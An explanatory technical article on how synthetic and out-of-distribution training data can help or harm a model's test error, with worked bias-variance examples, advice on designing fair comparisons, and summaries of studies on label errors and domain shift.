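# Synthetic and out-of-distribution training data: how they harm generalisation and how to limit the harm

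## What added data can do to a model

People who train machine-learning models often have fewer examples than they want, so they commonly add data from other sources, such as text written by a language model, images from a simulator, or records from a different hospital or country. Synthetic data are examples produced by a model, simulator or program. Out-of-distribution data are examples, synthetic or real, from a source that differs from the cases the model will face in use. Most synthetic data are out-of-distribution to some degree, because hardly any generator copies its subject perfectly. Adding such data can improve the model, make no difference or damage it, and the same batch can help one team and harm another that has more real data.

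### Training, testing and error

Suppose an estate agency wants a model that estimates the sale price of flats in its city. Its training set is a record of past sales, each pairing an advertisement (the input) with a price (the answer, or label). Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, until its estimates fit these records. A loss function measures the error in each estimate, often as the squared difference between the estimate and the actual price.

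A low loss on the training set proves little, since a large enough model can memorise it. So the agency keeps some sales out of training, as a test set, and averages the model's loss over them. It does this to estimate the test error, which is the average loss on new cases from the target distribution, the source of the cases the model will be used on. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, likewise evaluate a model only by its expected loss on the target distribution, wherever its training examples come from.

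Error has two parts, bias and variance. If the agency repeated the whole exercise many times, each time with a new training set of the same size, its estimate for a given flat would change. Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter, and bias is the gap between their average and the right answer. *Beyond Real Data* (Shidani, Farghly and colleagues, 2025) measures test error as the mean squared distance between the learned function and the true one, which equals the squared bias plus the variance. Adding data from the target distribution lowers the variance. Adding data from elsewhere usually does too, but it can also introduce bias.

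### Why people add data

Data scarcity gets the most attention. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of usable public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens (a token is roughly four-fifths of an English word). They forecast, with 80% confidence, that language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Their 90% range for the stock was 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, so the exact date is very uncertain, but the trend is harder to dispute. Web data grow roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially, according to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which lists non-English text, good code, mathematics and medical data as especially scarce. In *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, Stan (2026) reported that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of the world's web content.

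One response is to have a language model rewrite existing documents, for example as tutorials or lists of questions and answers. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes such rewrites as a standard part of modern pretraining corpora, the large text collections that language models first train on.

Cost is another reason to use generated data. Shidani and colleagues note that labelled brain scans are slow and expensive to collect, and in molecular or structural biology a single example may need a computationally intensive simulation or an expensive instrument. Generated examples are cheaper, but producing them still takes compute. Roberts and colleagues estimate that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and rewriting takes four: two to read the source and two to write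 the new version. If the rewriting model is as large as the model being trained, each rewritten token therefore takes two-thirds as much compute to produce as to train on, unless several training runs share the same rewrites.

Privacy rules out some real data. In 1993 the statistician Donald Rubin proposed synthetic census records, so that a statistical office could release a sample containing no actual long-form returns. Hospitals face the same problem with patients' records.

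And some cases are too rare to record. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless cars, described a simulator that can put its driving software in front of a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant. Waymo's cars could hardly film such events in useful numbers. (Test error is an average, so it would barely register an improvement on elephants. Anyone who adds data for the sake of rare cases needs to test on those cases separately.)

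### How added examples go wrong

The estate agency can run into trouble in three quite different ways.

The agency might buy records of country houses. Every price is correct, but the agency's flats range from 30 to 90 square metres and the houses start at 150, so the added inputs are unlike those the model will be used on.

Or it might take advertisements for real, unsold flats in its own city and ask a language model to guess the prices. If the guesses run 10% high, the inputs are right but the answers are wrong. Wrong answers attached to training inputs are called label noise, whether the errors are random or follow a rule, as they do here.

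A software fault might fill part of a training file of priced advertisements with random strings of characters, each with a price attached. No real advertisement looks like these strings, and they have no link to the prices for the model to learn. Such uninformative data take up training time and perhaps some of the model's capacity without improving its predictions.

Statisticians group the first two troubles under distribution shift, which is any difference between the distribution of the training data and the target distribution. P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X) is how likely each answer is for a given input. In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. In conditional shift, often called concept shift or concept drift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same input calls for a different answer. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) illustrates covariate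 shift with posts on two social platforms. A given post probably expresses the same sentiment on either platform, but the mix of posts differs.

Covariate shift does harm when the model is too simple to fit the true relation between inputs and labels. Suppose the price per square metre falls as homes get larger, so price follows a curve, but the agency fits a straight line. A line that fits the houses will misprice the flats, even though every label is correct. A model flexible enough to follow the whole curve need not suffer, given enough data, because the houses would determine one end of the curve and the flats the other. For models that are too simple, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* derives a classical correction for large samples, which is to weight each example by the ratio of how common its input is in the target population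 to how common it is in the sample. The country houses then get a weight of zero, because the agency never sells one, and this has the same effect as leaving them out.

Making a model more flexible doesn't help with conditional shift. If a 60-square-metre flat sells for half as much in one city as in another, and the training set mixes the two without recording the city, the best any model can do is predict a price in between. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on models that track what students know, calls conditional shift perhaps the hardest kind to adapt to, because P(Y|X) is what a supervised model estimates.

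The kind of data partly determines which shift to expect. Covariate shift prevails in images, according to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), because people label pictures consistently. Conditional shift prevails in tables of records, because tables leave out variables that matter. In the example of the two cities, the missing variable is the city. Adding it as a column turns the apparent conditional shift into covariate shift, which a good enough model can handle.

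*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual measure of conditional shift has no definite value where the inputs from the two sources do not overlap. The agency has no sale of a 200-square-metre flat to compare with that of a 200-square-metre house, so it cannot tell from its records whether one pricing rule covers both. Chen and Xia instead pair inputs across the two sources, using the way of moving one distribution onto the other that requires the least total movement, and measure how far the answers differ within pairs. This always gives a value, but if every pair matches a flat with a much larger house, the prices will differ even under a single rule. The measure is therefore most informative when the paired inputs are close together.

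### One formula with both benefit and harm

Jain and colleagues give an example simple enough to solve by hand. The task is to estimate the mean of a distribution in d dimensions: the average price, say, if d is 1, or ten separate averages if d is 10. There are n real points, scattered around the true mean with a variance of 1 in each dimension. There are also m added points with the same scatter around a different mean, at distance D from the true one. Pool all the points, take their average, and the expected squared distance from the true mean is

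(m/(n+m))² × D² + d/(n+m)

The fraction m/(n+m) is the share of added data in the training set. Averaged over many repetitions, the pooled average lies that fraction of the way from the true mean to the wrong one, so it misses the true mean by m/(n+m) times D. Squaring this gives the first term, the bias. The second term is the variance. An average of n+m independent points has a variance of 1/(n+m) in each dimension, and summing over the d dimensions gives d/(n+m).

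Take 100 real points in 10 dimensions, with D² = 0.2:

| Added points (m) | Share | Bias term | Variance term | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |
| 33 | 25% | 0.0123 | 0.0752 | 0.0875 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.1000 |
| 900 | 90% | 0.1620 | 0.0100 | 0.1720 |

With 33 added points, the error falls from 0.100 to about 0.088. With 100, it returns to 0.100, and with 900 it rises to 0.172. If those 900 points had been real, the error would have fallen to 0.010. As m grows without limit, the error approaches D², or 0.2, which is what the added data would give alone.

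The error falls and then rises because the variance and bias terms respond differently to the share of added data, p. The variance term, (1 − p) × d/n, falls linearly as p rises, while the bias term grows with p². A small share therefore usually lowers the error. If the added data's mean is far enough off, though, even a small share raises it. In this example, a single added point does harm once D² passes about 10. The error is lowest at p = d/(2nD²), here a quarter, and returns to its starting value at twice that share.

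The amount of real data matters as much as the quality of the added data. If D² is no larger than d/n, the error from the real data alone, then no number of added points can make the pooled estimate worse than one from just the real data. With these figures, that is true for anyone with 50 or fewer real points. Someone with 20 real points who adds the same 900 sees the error fall from 0.5 to about 0.2. For someone with 1,000 real points, adding more than about 53 makes the estimate worse than using the real data alone. So a report that a synthetic dataset "helped" means little unless it also gives the number of real examples used.

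The bias term seen in mean estimation also appears in linear regression. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, study real inputs labelled by a biased teacher model, which creates conditional shift without covariate shift. When training mixes this synthetic data with real data at random, with a fixed synthetic share p, the error in excess of the best achievable levels off at a floor of order p² times the squared mismatch between teacher and truth, however large the dataset grows. The teacher's systematic error produces this floor, while random label errors add to the variance, which shrinks with more data.

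Shidani and colleagues found the same U-shaped curve with brain scans. They trained a model to outline multiple sclerosis lesions on 100 real scans, then added synthetic ones in ratios from 0.25 to 8 per real scan. Synthetic scans first lowered the validation loss (the loss on 20 scans kept out of training) and then raised it, while adding real scans instead kept lowering it. The curve was sharper when the researchers added noise to the synthetic scans. They had trained their generator on the rest of the real scans from the same source, so part of the early gain probably came from data on patients outside the 100, and a hospital with only 100 scans to train a generator on should expect a smaller gain.

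All this assumes that every point has equal weight. Jain and colleagues show that giving the added points a separate, well-chosen weight removes the harm in the mean-estimation example. But the right weight depends on D, which nobody knows in practice. The mean of the 100 real points has an expected squared distance of 0.1 from the true mean, which is half the D² that the user is trying to detect. A user with fewer real points needs the added data more but can measure the mismatch even less accurately.

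### The order of decisions

The first step, before adding any data, is to hold back a test set from the target distribution and choose the baseline that the enlarged training set has to beat. The second is to check the added data for shifted inputs, wrong labels and uninformative examples, since each needs a different remedy. The weight and share of the added data come next, because the best values depend on its mismatch with the target distribution and on the number of real examples. A verifier (a program, a model or a person) can then filter generated examples by accepting or rejecting them before training. If filtering reduces the mismatch, it may be worth increasing the share. The last step is to decide how to guard against repeated reuse, where a model's output is used to train its successors and errors can build up over several generations.

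## Setting up a comparison that can show harm

Before the estate agency adds anything to its record of sales, it has to decide what to test on, which training sets to compare and how long to train on each. A bad choice can hide harm or make harmless data look harmful.

### The test set

The test cases must be real and come from the target distribution. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?*, point out that nobody can tell from a simulator's output alone whether training on it will help. In an extreme example, *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) trains a classifier on synthetic data with correct labels and real data with inverted labels. The classifier did badly on real data, but anyone who chose models by their scores on synthetic data would not have known.

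The generator should have no access to the test set, because its output may otherwise carry the answers into training. *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification* (Brundage, 2026) studied models that find names, places and dates in vets' notes so that software can remove them. Brundage split the real notes before generating anything, using 1,249 for training and for prompting the language model, and 3,750 for testing. A public test set is riskier because a commercial language model may already have been trained on it.

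Real data can also leak between the training and test sets. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, found that about 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training set, so a model can classify them by recalling a page it has seen. The agency would have the same problem if it advertised a flat twice and put one advertisement in the training set and the other in the test set.

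### Wrong labels in test sets

People also need to check the test labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged items whose labels had a low probability under a trained model, and crowd workers confirmed about half of the flags they checked. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for doodles. For ImageNet, a set of 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes, it was 6%. But experts found errors in 16% of a sample of photographs that the algorithm had not flagged, which put the true rate nearer 20%.

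Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged, but nearly reversed their ranking on the mislabelled images. On those images, NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that the larger models had learned the systematic mistakes in the labels. Some of the reversal probably comes from the method, since the suspect images and proposed alternative labels came from a close relative of ResNet-18. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if mislabelled images made up 9% of the test set instead of 3%.

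Later audits have found many more label errors. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled the whole ImageNet set and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. A third of the photographs show objects from several classes, and 3.8% show no object from any class. The new labels reverse some close results. For example, EfficientNetV2, a model trained on ImageNet's own labels, beats the image-and-text model SigLIP2-g by 0.3 points on the old labels but loses to it by 0.8 on the new ones. The new scoring also accepts any class present in the picture, so correcting the errors accounts for only part of that change.

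Some test sets are much worse. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found faults in 52.8% and 62.8% of the examples in two benchmarks for turning questions into database queries. When they corrected a sample of 100 examples, some of the 16 systems tested moved by as many as nine places in the rankings. The sample was small, but rankings on the uncorrected sample agreed well with those on the full set (a rank correlation of 0.85) and poorly with those on the corrected sample (0.32). *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) also found wrong answers from older benchmarks repeated unchanged in newer ones.

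Errors in the test labels affect a comparison of training sets differently depending on which training data share them. If the real training data have the same faulty labels as the test set, the model trained only on real data scores higher for reproducing them, and correctly labelled added data look worse than they are. If one language model labelled both the added data and the test set, the comparison favours the added data instead. For example, the agency's guessed prices, which are 10% too high, would look excellent against test prices guessed by the same model. Errors unrelated to either training set only make the difference look smaller. With two possible answers and 10% of test labels wrong at random, a true difference of 1 point shrinks to 0.8.

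If checking every label costs too much, people can compare two classifiers by checking only the labels of items on which their answers differ, without knowing which classifier gave which answer. Where the answers match, correcting a label changes both scores equally, so it doesn't affect the gap between them.

### The training sets to compare

Researchers call each version of the training set an arm, as in a medical trial. The first arm is the real data alone, and the second is the real data plus the added data. Comparing models trained on these two arms shows whether the added data does harm, and two further arms help to explain the result.

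One of these uses the added data alone, which exposes the mismatch with the target. The other arm combines the real data with an equal number of further real examples, if the team can get them. In the mean-estimation example of the previous section, 33 added points cut the error from 0.100 to 0.088, while 33 further real points would have cut it to 0.075. The added points were therefore worth about half as much as real ones. A team with no further real examples can run the whole comparison on half of its real data and draw on the other half for this arm. (For generated images, real ones retrieved from the generator's own training data are another useful baseline.)

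*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) compared three ways of training language models with equal compute. The baseline repeated a limited body of real text, the second arm mixed in synthetic text, and the "oracle" arm used far more distinct real text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the synthetic text delivered about 43% of the oracle's gain in question-answering accuracy over the baseline for a model with 3 billion parameters, and 58% for one with 6 billion.

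### What to hold constant

A model trained on a larger dataset usually also gets more updates (adjustments of its parameters). *A Real-Calibrated Synthetic-First Data Engine* (2026) acknowledges that the small gain in its mixed arms might have come from this extra training, because those arms had over 2,000 images, against 1,589 in the real-only arm, and received more updates.

In Brundage, the same pool of synthetic notes led to three different conclusions, depending on what the comparison held constant. The scores below are F1 (higher is better), which combines the fraction of flagged items that are identifiers with the fraction of identifiers that the model finds.

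| Held constant | Real notes only | 50% synthetic | 90% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data, with all real notes kept | 0.830 | 0.866 | 0.890 |
| Number of updates (4,000) | 0.886 | 0.895 | 0.865 |
| Number of notes, with synthetic replacing real | 0.847 | 0.843 | 0.817 |

In the first row, each real note appears equally often in every arm, but the total amount of training differs. At 16 notes per update and up to eight passes, the real-only model had about 630 updates and the 90%-synthetic model about 5,800. Training the real-only model for 4,000 updates raised its score from 0.830 to 0.886, nearly as large a gain as the synthetic notes had seemed to give. In the second row, the half-synthetic model's small lead is within the variation between training runs, but the 90%-synthetic model's lower score is probably a real effect. In the third row, the synthetic notes clearly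 do harm. Replacing 95% of the real notes with synthetic ones raised the proportion of test notes with at least one missed identifier from 3.64% to 5.45%.

Someone with a fixed computing budget needs the second comparison, and someone hoping to collect fewer real notes needs the third. The first comparison shows what happens if a team adds data and changes nothing else, but it cannot separate the effect of the data from that of longer training. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (Peng and Jin, 2025) reports a similar reversal on ImageNet. Adding as many wrongly labelled examples as correct ones raised accuracy from 73.8% to 74.8% when training was doubled, but lowered it to 71.1% when total training was held fixed.

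Researchers who fix a compute budget should also state whether it includes generating the data. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), the synthetic arm used about 5.0 times as much compute as repeating the real text for a model with 400 million parameters, and 2.6 times as much for a model with 1.1 billion. Both figures include training and running the generator.

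If data are scarce and compute is plentiful, the best result at any amount of compute is a better guide. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) defines this as the lowest loss a dataset can give across all model sizes and training lengths. The paper compares a sample of unfiltered web text with five filtered versions. The unfiltered sample contains each filtered version plus everything that filter would discard, so the comparison also tests the effect of adding data. The unfiltered sample gave the worst of the six models at low compute but the best at high compute. Nobody can search every model size and training length, so researchers increase both until the loss stops falling or they reach their budget.

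Using identical settings for both datasets can also mislead, because the settings may suit one dataset better than the other. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a small language model on two versions of a web dataset, one with more duplicates removed. Slightly raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, reversed which version performed better. Wang and colleagues argue for tuning the settings separately for each dataset. Where that takes too much compute, they recommend small trial runs with a very low learning rate. These runs ranked 23 datasets in nearly the same order as larger, fully tuned models did. The team should do any such tuning on a validation set, a second set of real cases kept apart from both training and test data.

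### Sizes, subgroups and rare cases

Testing only one quantity of added data can miss both benefit and harm. In the mean-estimation example, a team that tried only 100 added points would have seen no effect, although 33 helped and 900 did serious harm. A reasonable first set of trials would add a quarter as many examples as there are real ones, then an equal number, then four times as many. But each extra size tested raises the chance of a false alarm. With five sizes and a test that gives a false alarm one time in 20, the chance of at least one can reach about 23%. It is safer to choose the size on the validation set and use the test set once, for the final comparison with the baseline.

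Rare cases need to be scored separately to reveal harm as well as benefit. If ground-floor flats are 2% of the test set, a classifier that loses 10 points of accuracy on them loses only 0.2 points overall. Brundage found this kind of loss when varying how many of the synthetic notes contained no identifiers. F1 was highest, at 0.888, when none of the synthetic notes contained identifiers, but 3.39% of test notes then had a missed identifier, compared with a low of 3.09% when all the synthetic notes contained identifiers. Models trained on many identifier-free notes raised fewer false alarms but missed more of the rarer identifiers, such as dates and places. Those misses would matter far more than false alarms to someone releasing the notes.

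The team should define its subgroups by features such as location or weather before it sees any results. Tests for shortcut heuristics, where a model gets the right answer for the wrong reason, can be another subgroup. If the team builds a "hard" subset from cases that current models fail, it should check the labels first, because many may be wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) examined the ImageNet photographs that all 66 classifiers in a group got wrong, and found that 61% were mislabeled, against 11.1% of the full set.

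### How small a loss the test can detect

Suppose the test set has 10,000 items, and on 600 of them (6%) one model is right and the other wrong. Only these 600 items affect the difference in accuracy. If the models are equally good, each should be right on about 300, and the gap between their counts has a standard deviation of √600, or about 24.5 items. Dividing by 10,000 gives a standard error of about 0.25 percentage points for the difference in accuracy. If the model with added data scores 0.5 points lower, it is right on 275 of the 600 items and the other model is right on 325. That loss is 2.04 standard errors, just past the usual threshold of 1.96, which the difference between equally good models would exceed in either direction about one time in 20.

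So a loss of 0.5 points is only just detectable. If the true loss is 0.5 points, the measured loss will vary around that value and fall below the threshold nearly half the time. The team needs about 19,000 test items for an 80% chance of detecting it. For a subgroup of 200 items with the same rate of disagreement, the standard error is 1.7 points, so even a loss of 3 points could go undetected.

These figures assume that both models answer the same items. If each model were tested on a separate set of 10,000 items, the standard error of the difference would rise to 0.42 points at 90% accuracy.

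Training also adds chance variation, through the model's starting parameters and the order of the examples. *A Real-Calibrated Synthetic-First Data Engine* trained each arm once and acknowledges that its gain is no larger than the expected variation between runs. It recommends three to five runs per arm. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.42 points, and averaging five runs per arm reduces it to 0.19.

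A result below the threshold doesn't show that the added data are harmless. Even if the two models score the same on the 10,000 items, a true loss of nearly 0.5 points remains plausible. The team should therefore decide beforehand how large a loss it would accept, and add the data only if the result rules out a larger loss.

Collecting more test cases because the first batch was inconclusive also raises the rate of false alarms in an ordinary test. Tao and colleagues describe sequential tests that let a team add cases without this problem. In the simplest, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes part of it on each new test case, betting that the model with added data will do better. If the added data do not help, the gambler's chance of ever reaching ten units is at most one in ten, so the team can stop and declare the data useful once the gambler has ten units. In one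 of their examples this took about 1,410 real test cases. A faster version took 680, but it assumes that added data never do harm on average, so it is unsuitable for a team that suspects harm. To look for harm, the team can run the simple version with the bets reversed.

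## When real data from elsewhere raise the test error

De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that the U-shaped error curve seen in mean estimation also occurs in classifiers. A few out-of-distribution (OOD) examples can lower the test error, while many more from the same source raise it above its starting value. They derived the curve exactly for a very simple classifier, then looked for it in neural networks trained on images. The OOD examples in these experiments are not identified as OOD, so every example counts equally in training.

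### A classifier with one threshold

The simple classifier sorts cases into two equally common classes by a single number. The paper doesn't say what the number represents, but it could be a blood test reading. At one hospital, readings average −5 for healthy patients and +5 for ill ones. The standard deviation in each group is 10, so the groups overlap heavily. The best rule, calling a patient ill if the reading is above 0, misclassifies 30.85% of patients.

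The hospital doesn't know the two averages, so it estimates them from 100 patients and puts its threshold halfway between the estimates. In this setting, that is equivalent to Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method. The hospital then adds patients from a second hospital, where the instrument reads 1.6 higher for everyone. All the diagnoses are correct, but the best threshold for the second hospital's readings is 1.6. This is conditional shift, since a patient with a reading of 1 is probably ill at the first hospital but probably healthy at the second.

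With n patients from the first hospital and m from the second, the estimated threshold is off by 1.6 × m/(n+m) on average, and its variance is 100/(n+m). The threshold's mean squared error is the square of the first quantity plus the second, as in the pooled mean-estimation formula. For n = 100:

| Added patients | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error of threshold | Patients misclassified |
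|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30.94% |
| 28 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 30.93% |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 0.09 | 2.21 | 31.05% |

De Silva and colleagues mark 28 as the best number of patients to add. Their formula puts the minimum test error nearer 24, but the curve is almost flat there. Adding more than about 64 patients makes the threshold worse than adding none.

The effect on diagnoses is tiny. Adding 28 patients prevents about one mistake in 12,000 diagnoses, and adding 1,000 causes about one extra mistake in 950. A test set of 10,000 cases would be too small to detect either change. The changes are small because healthy and ill patients are equally common at readings near 0, so a slightly misplaced threshold adds mistakes of one kind but removes nearly as many of the other. Even unlimited patients from the second hospital would raise the error only to 31.08%.

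This example proves that the error can fall and then rise, but it is little guide to how much that matters. A larger shift does more damage. If the second instrument read 10 higher, adding unlimited patients from it would raise the error to 37.9%. But adding a few would then bring almost no benefit, because even two are too many.

### Image experiments

De Silva and colleagues found the same pattern in several image collections, all with very few real examples:

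| Task on the target images | Real examples | Added images | Test error as the added images increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds or cats (CIFAR-10) | 100 | The same classes, rotated | Falls for small angles; falls, then rises for large ones |
| Frogs or horses (CIFAR-10) | 100 | The same classes, blurred | Falls for light blur; falls, then rises for heavy blur |
| Ten handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | Rotated digits | Falls, then rises for large angles |
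| Photos of dogs, elephants or horses (PACS) | 30 | Sketches | Falls, then rises |
| Photos of birds or planes (DomainNet) | 50 | Other styles of picture | Falls, then rises for some styles |
| Photos of 40 kinds of animal (DomainNet) | 200 | Paintings, quick drawings or sketches | Falls, then rises for two of the three |
| Ten classes (CIFAR-10 images in CINIC-10) | 100 | ImageNet pictures of the same classes | Falls throughout |

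Test error can start to rise again as data are added without exceeding its level before any were added. When one network learned from 100 upright pictures of birds and cats plus 2,000 rotated by 60 or 135 degrees, its error was higher than with fewer rotated pictures. A smaller network showed clearer harm, doing worse with 5,000 pictures rotated by 135 degrees than with no rotated pictures. The comparison with no rotated pictures is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to keep such data in the training set.

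The models were also far weaker than most models used in practice. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, but these experiments used 50 or fewer. In the 40-animal task, with five photos of each animal, the network had an error rate of about 85%, compared with 97.5% for random guessing. Most results are averages over ten training runs (three for the 40-animal task).

In the CINIC-10 experiment, the added ImageNet images showed the same ten classes as the target images and were the same size. They lowered the test error at every quantity tried, although more slowly than additional CIFAR-10 images did. A measurable distribution shift is therefore not enough to predict that added data will raise the error.

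### Why the usual remedies did not remove the harm

De Silva and colleagues tried three common remedies on a hard case. The real data were 100 pictures of birds and cats, and the added data were pictures of ships and trucks. Ships had the same label as one of the animals and trucks had the same label as the other, so a model could learn almost nothing about birds and cats from the added pictures.

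Data augmentation makes altered copies of the training pictures, here by cropping and flipping them at random. Pre-training meant training the network on 14,000 ImageNet pictures of birds and cats before the mixed data. Both lowered the error overall, but it still rose as the share of ships and trucks grew. The error also rose with the third remedy, which was to search for the best training settings again for each quantity of added data, using a validation set of only birds and cats. A team with unmarked data could expect less help from this search, because its validation set would contain OOD examples too.

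The likely reason is that none of these remedies changes what training minimises. With 100 real pictures and 1,000 added pictures of ships and trucks, the added ones make up 91% of the examples in the average loss. Augmentation alters the ships as well as the birds. Pre-training gives the network a better starting point, but the later training on mixed data moves it away from that point. Tuning changes settings such as the learning rate, which don't affect how much each source of data counts in the loss.

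A team that knowingly adds data can avoid this situation by recording the source of every example. It can then give the added examples a lower weight, which De Silva and colleagues also tested. *Unified Optimization of Source Weights and Transfer Quantities in Multi-Source Transfer Learning* (2026) proves that, for large samples, using all the added data is optimal when the weights can be adjusted freely.

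### What changes as real data accumulate

As in mean estimation, the effect of an addition depends on the amount of real data. These are the threshold's mean squared errors for the blood test, with the shift still at 1.6:

| Own patients | None added | 28 added | 1,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.00 | 2.95 | 2.56 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 2.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.69 |

A hospital with 20 patients of its own lowers its mean squared error by adding any number of outside patients. A hospital with 1,000 can lower it by at most about 1%, because little variance is left to remove. But adding 10,000 outside patients, the same ratio as adding 1,000 to 100, would raise the larger hospital's error from 0.10 to 2.12.

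When De Silva and colleagues increased the real data for rotated digits and for the 40 animals, the initial fall in error likewise shrank or disappeared. A small addition of data from elsewhere then helps less, and with enough real data the error may rise from the start. How much real data this takes depends on the task. In a noisier version of the two-class example, with averages of ±6 and a standard deviation of 16, a small addition still helps at 500 real examples.

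*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) estimated how much other hospitals' data help a hospital predict outcomes such as kidney injury. For five of its main datasets, the outside data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they added nothing once a hospital had around 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own. Less similar hospitals gained much less. For one dataset, PICdb, the outside data were only as useful as data from 100 local patients on two of the prediction tasks.

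*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) found that adding abnormal images from outside collections lowered AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one. Training on the target collection alone gave an AUC of 0.737. Adding abnormal images from one outside collection lowered it to 0.644, from another to 0.640, and from both to 0.620. Since all the normal images came from the target collection, a model could do well in training by recognising where an image came from, which is useless when every test image has the same origin. Adding far fewer outside images might have done less damage, but the cause here is that only abnormal ones were added, and the obvious next step is to try adding normal images from the same outside collections.

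### The Ben-David bound

Learning theory has long had a formula that combines sample size with mismatch. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the test error of a two-class classifier trained on data from two sources. If every example has equal weight and N = n + m, the test error is at most

best error + 4 × √[(2V ln(2(N+1)) + 2 ln(8/δ)) / N] + 2 × (m/N) × (d/2 + λ)

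The best error is the lowest error that any classifier of the chosen type can reach on the target distribution. For the blood test, it is 0.3085.

The square-root term accounts for chance variation in which examples end up in a finite training set, and it shrinks as N grows. V is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a type of classifier is. De Silva and colleagues take it to be 2 for a single threshold. The limit can fail with probability δ, which the user chooses.

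The last term accounts for the mismatch between the two sources, and it grows with the share of added data, m/N. Two classifiers of the chosen type may disagree at different rates on inputs from each source, and d is twice the largest possible difference between those rates. Because d depends only on inputs, a team can estimate it without labels, though this requires a further allowance for sampling error. λ is the lowest sum of error rates on the two sources that a single classifier can achieve, so it is large if no classifier suits both.

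For the blood test with 100 real patients and δ = 0.05, the numbers are:

| Added patients | Square-root term | Mismatch term | Bound | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 0 | 2.55 | 0.3094 |
| 28 | 2.01 | 0.30 | 2.61 | 0.3093 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 2.31 | 0.3105 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 2.55 excludes no possible value. Bringing the bound below 0.5, the error rate of a coin toss, would take about 23,000 real patients, with no others added. The bound also rises where the true error falls, and ends lower where the true error ends higher. De Silva and colleagues likewise found that the bound did not follow the true error, although the shapes of the two curves agreed somewhat better for large shifts.

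Much of the bound's looseness comes from λ. In this example λ is 0.62, because even the best shared threshold misclassifies about 31% of patients at each hospital. Nearly all of that error comes from the overlap between healthy and ill patients, and λ would still be 0.617 if the two instruments were identical. The bound therefore adds a penalty even for perfectly matched data. The square-root term is loose because it has to hold for every possible distribution. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that d is loose because it takes the worst case over two classifiers at once.

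Ben-David and colleagues called their data, about 1,600 labelled reviews per type of product, "much too small" for the bound to give useful numbers, and instead used it to compare weights for the two sources. It worked better for this purpose, as weights that gave a low bound also gave low test error. The bound also reflects how outside data become less valuable as target data increase. For one setting modelled on these reviews, it implies that about 3,130 target examples would make any amount of data from the other source useless.

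### Theories that do predict the turning point

An upper limit can rise while the error itself falls, so predicting the turning point requires a formula for the error. De Silva and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier prediction of the effect, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics*, had already derived one for linear regression. They considered two sources with similar inputs but different true coefficients. With 100 coefficients, 300 real examples and a noise standard deviation of one half, the outcome depends on the squared distance between the two sets of coefficients:

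- up to 0.125, any amount of added data helps;
- between 0.125 and 0.375, added data help only up to a certain amount;
- from 0.375, any amount does harm.

The lower cutoff equals the avoidable error of a model trained on the real data alone, just as in mean estimation.

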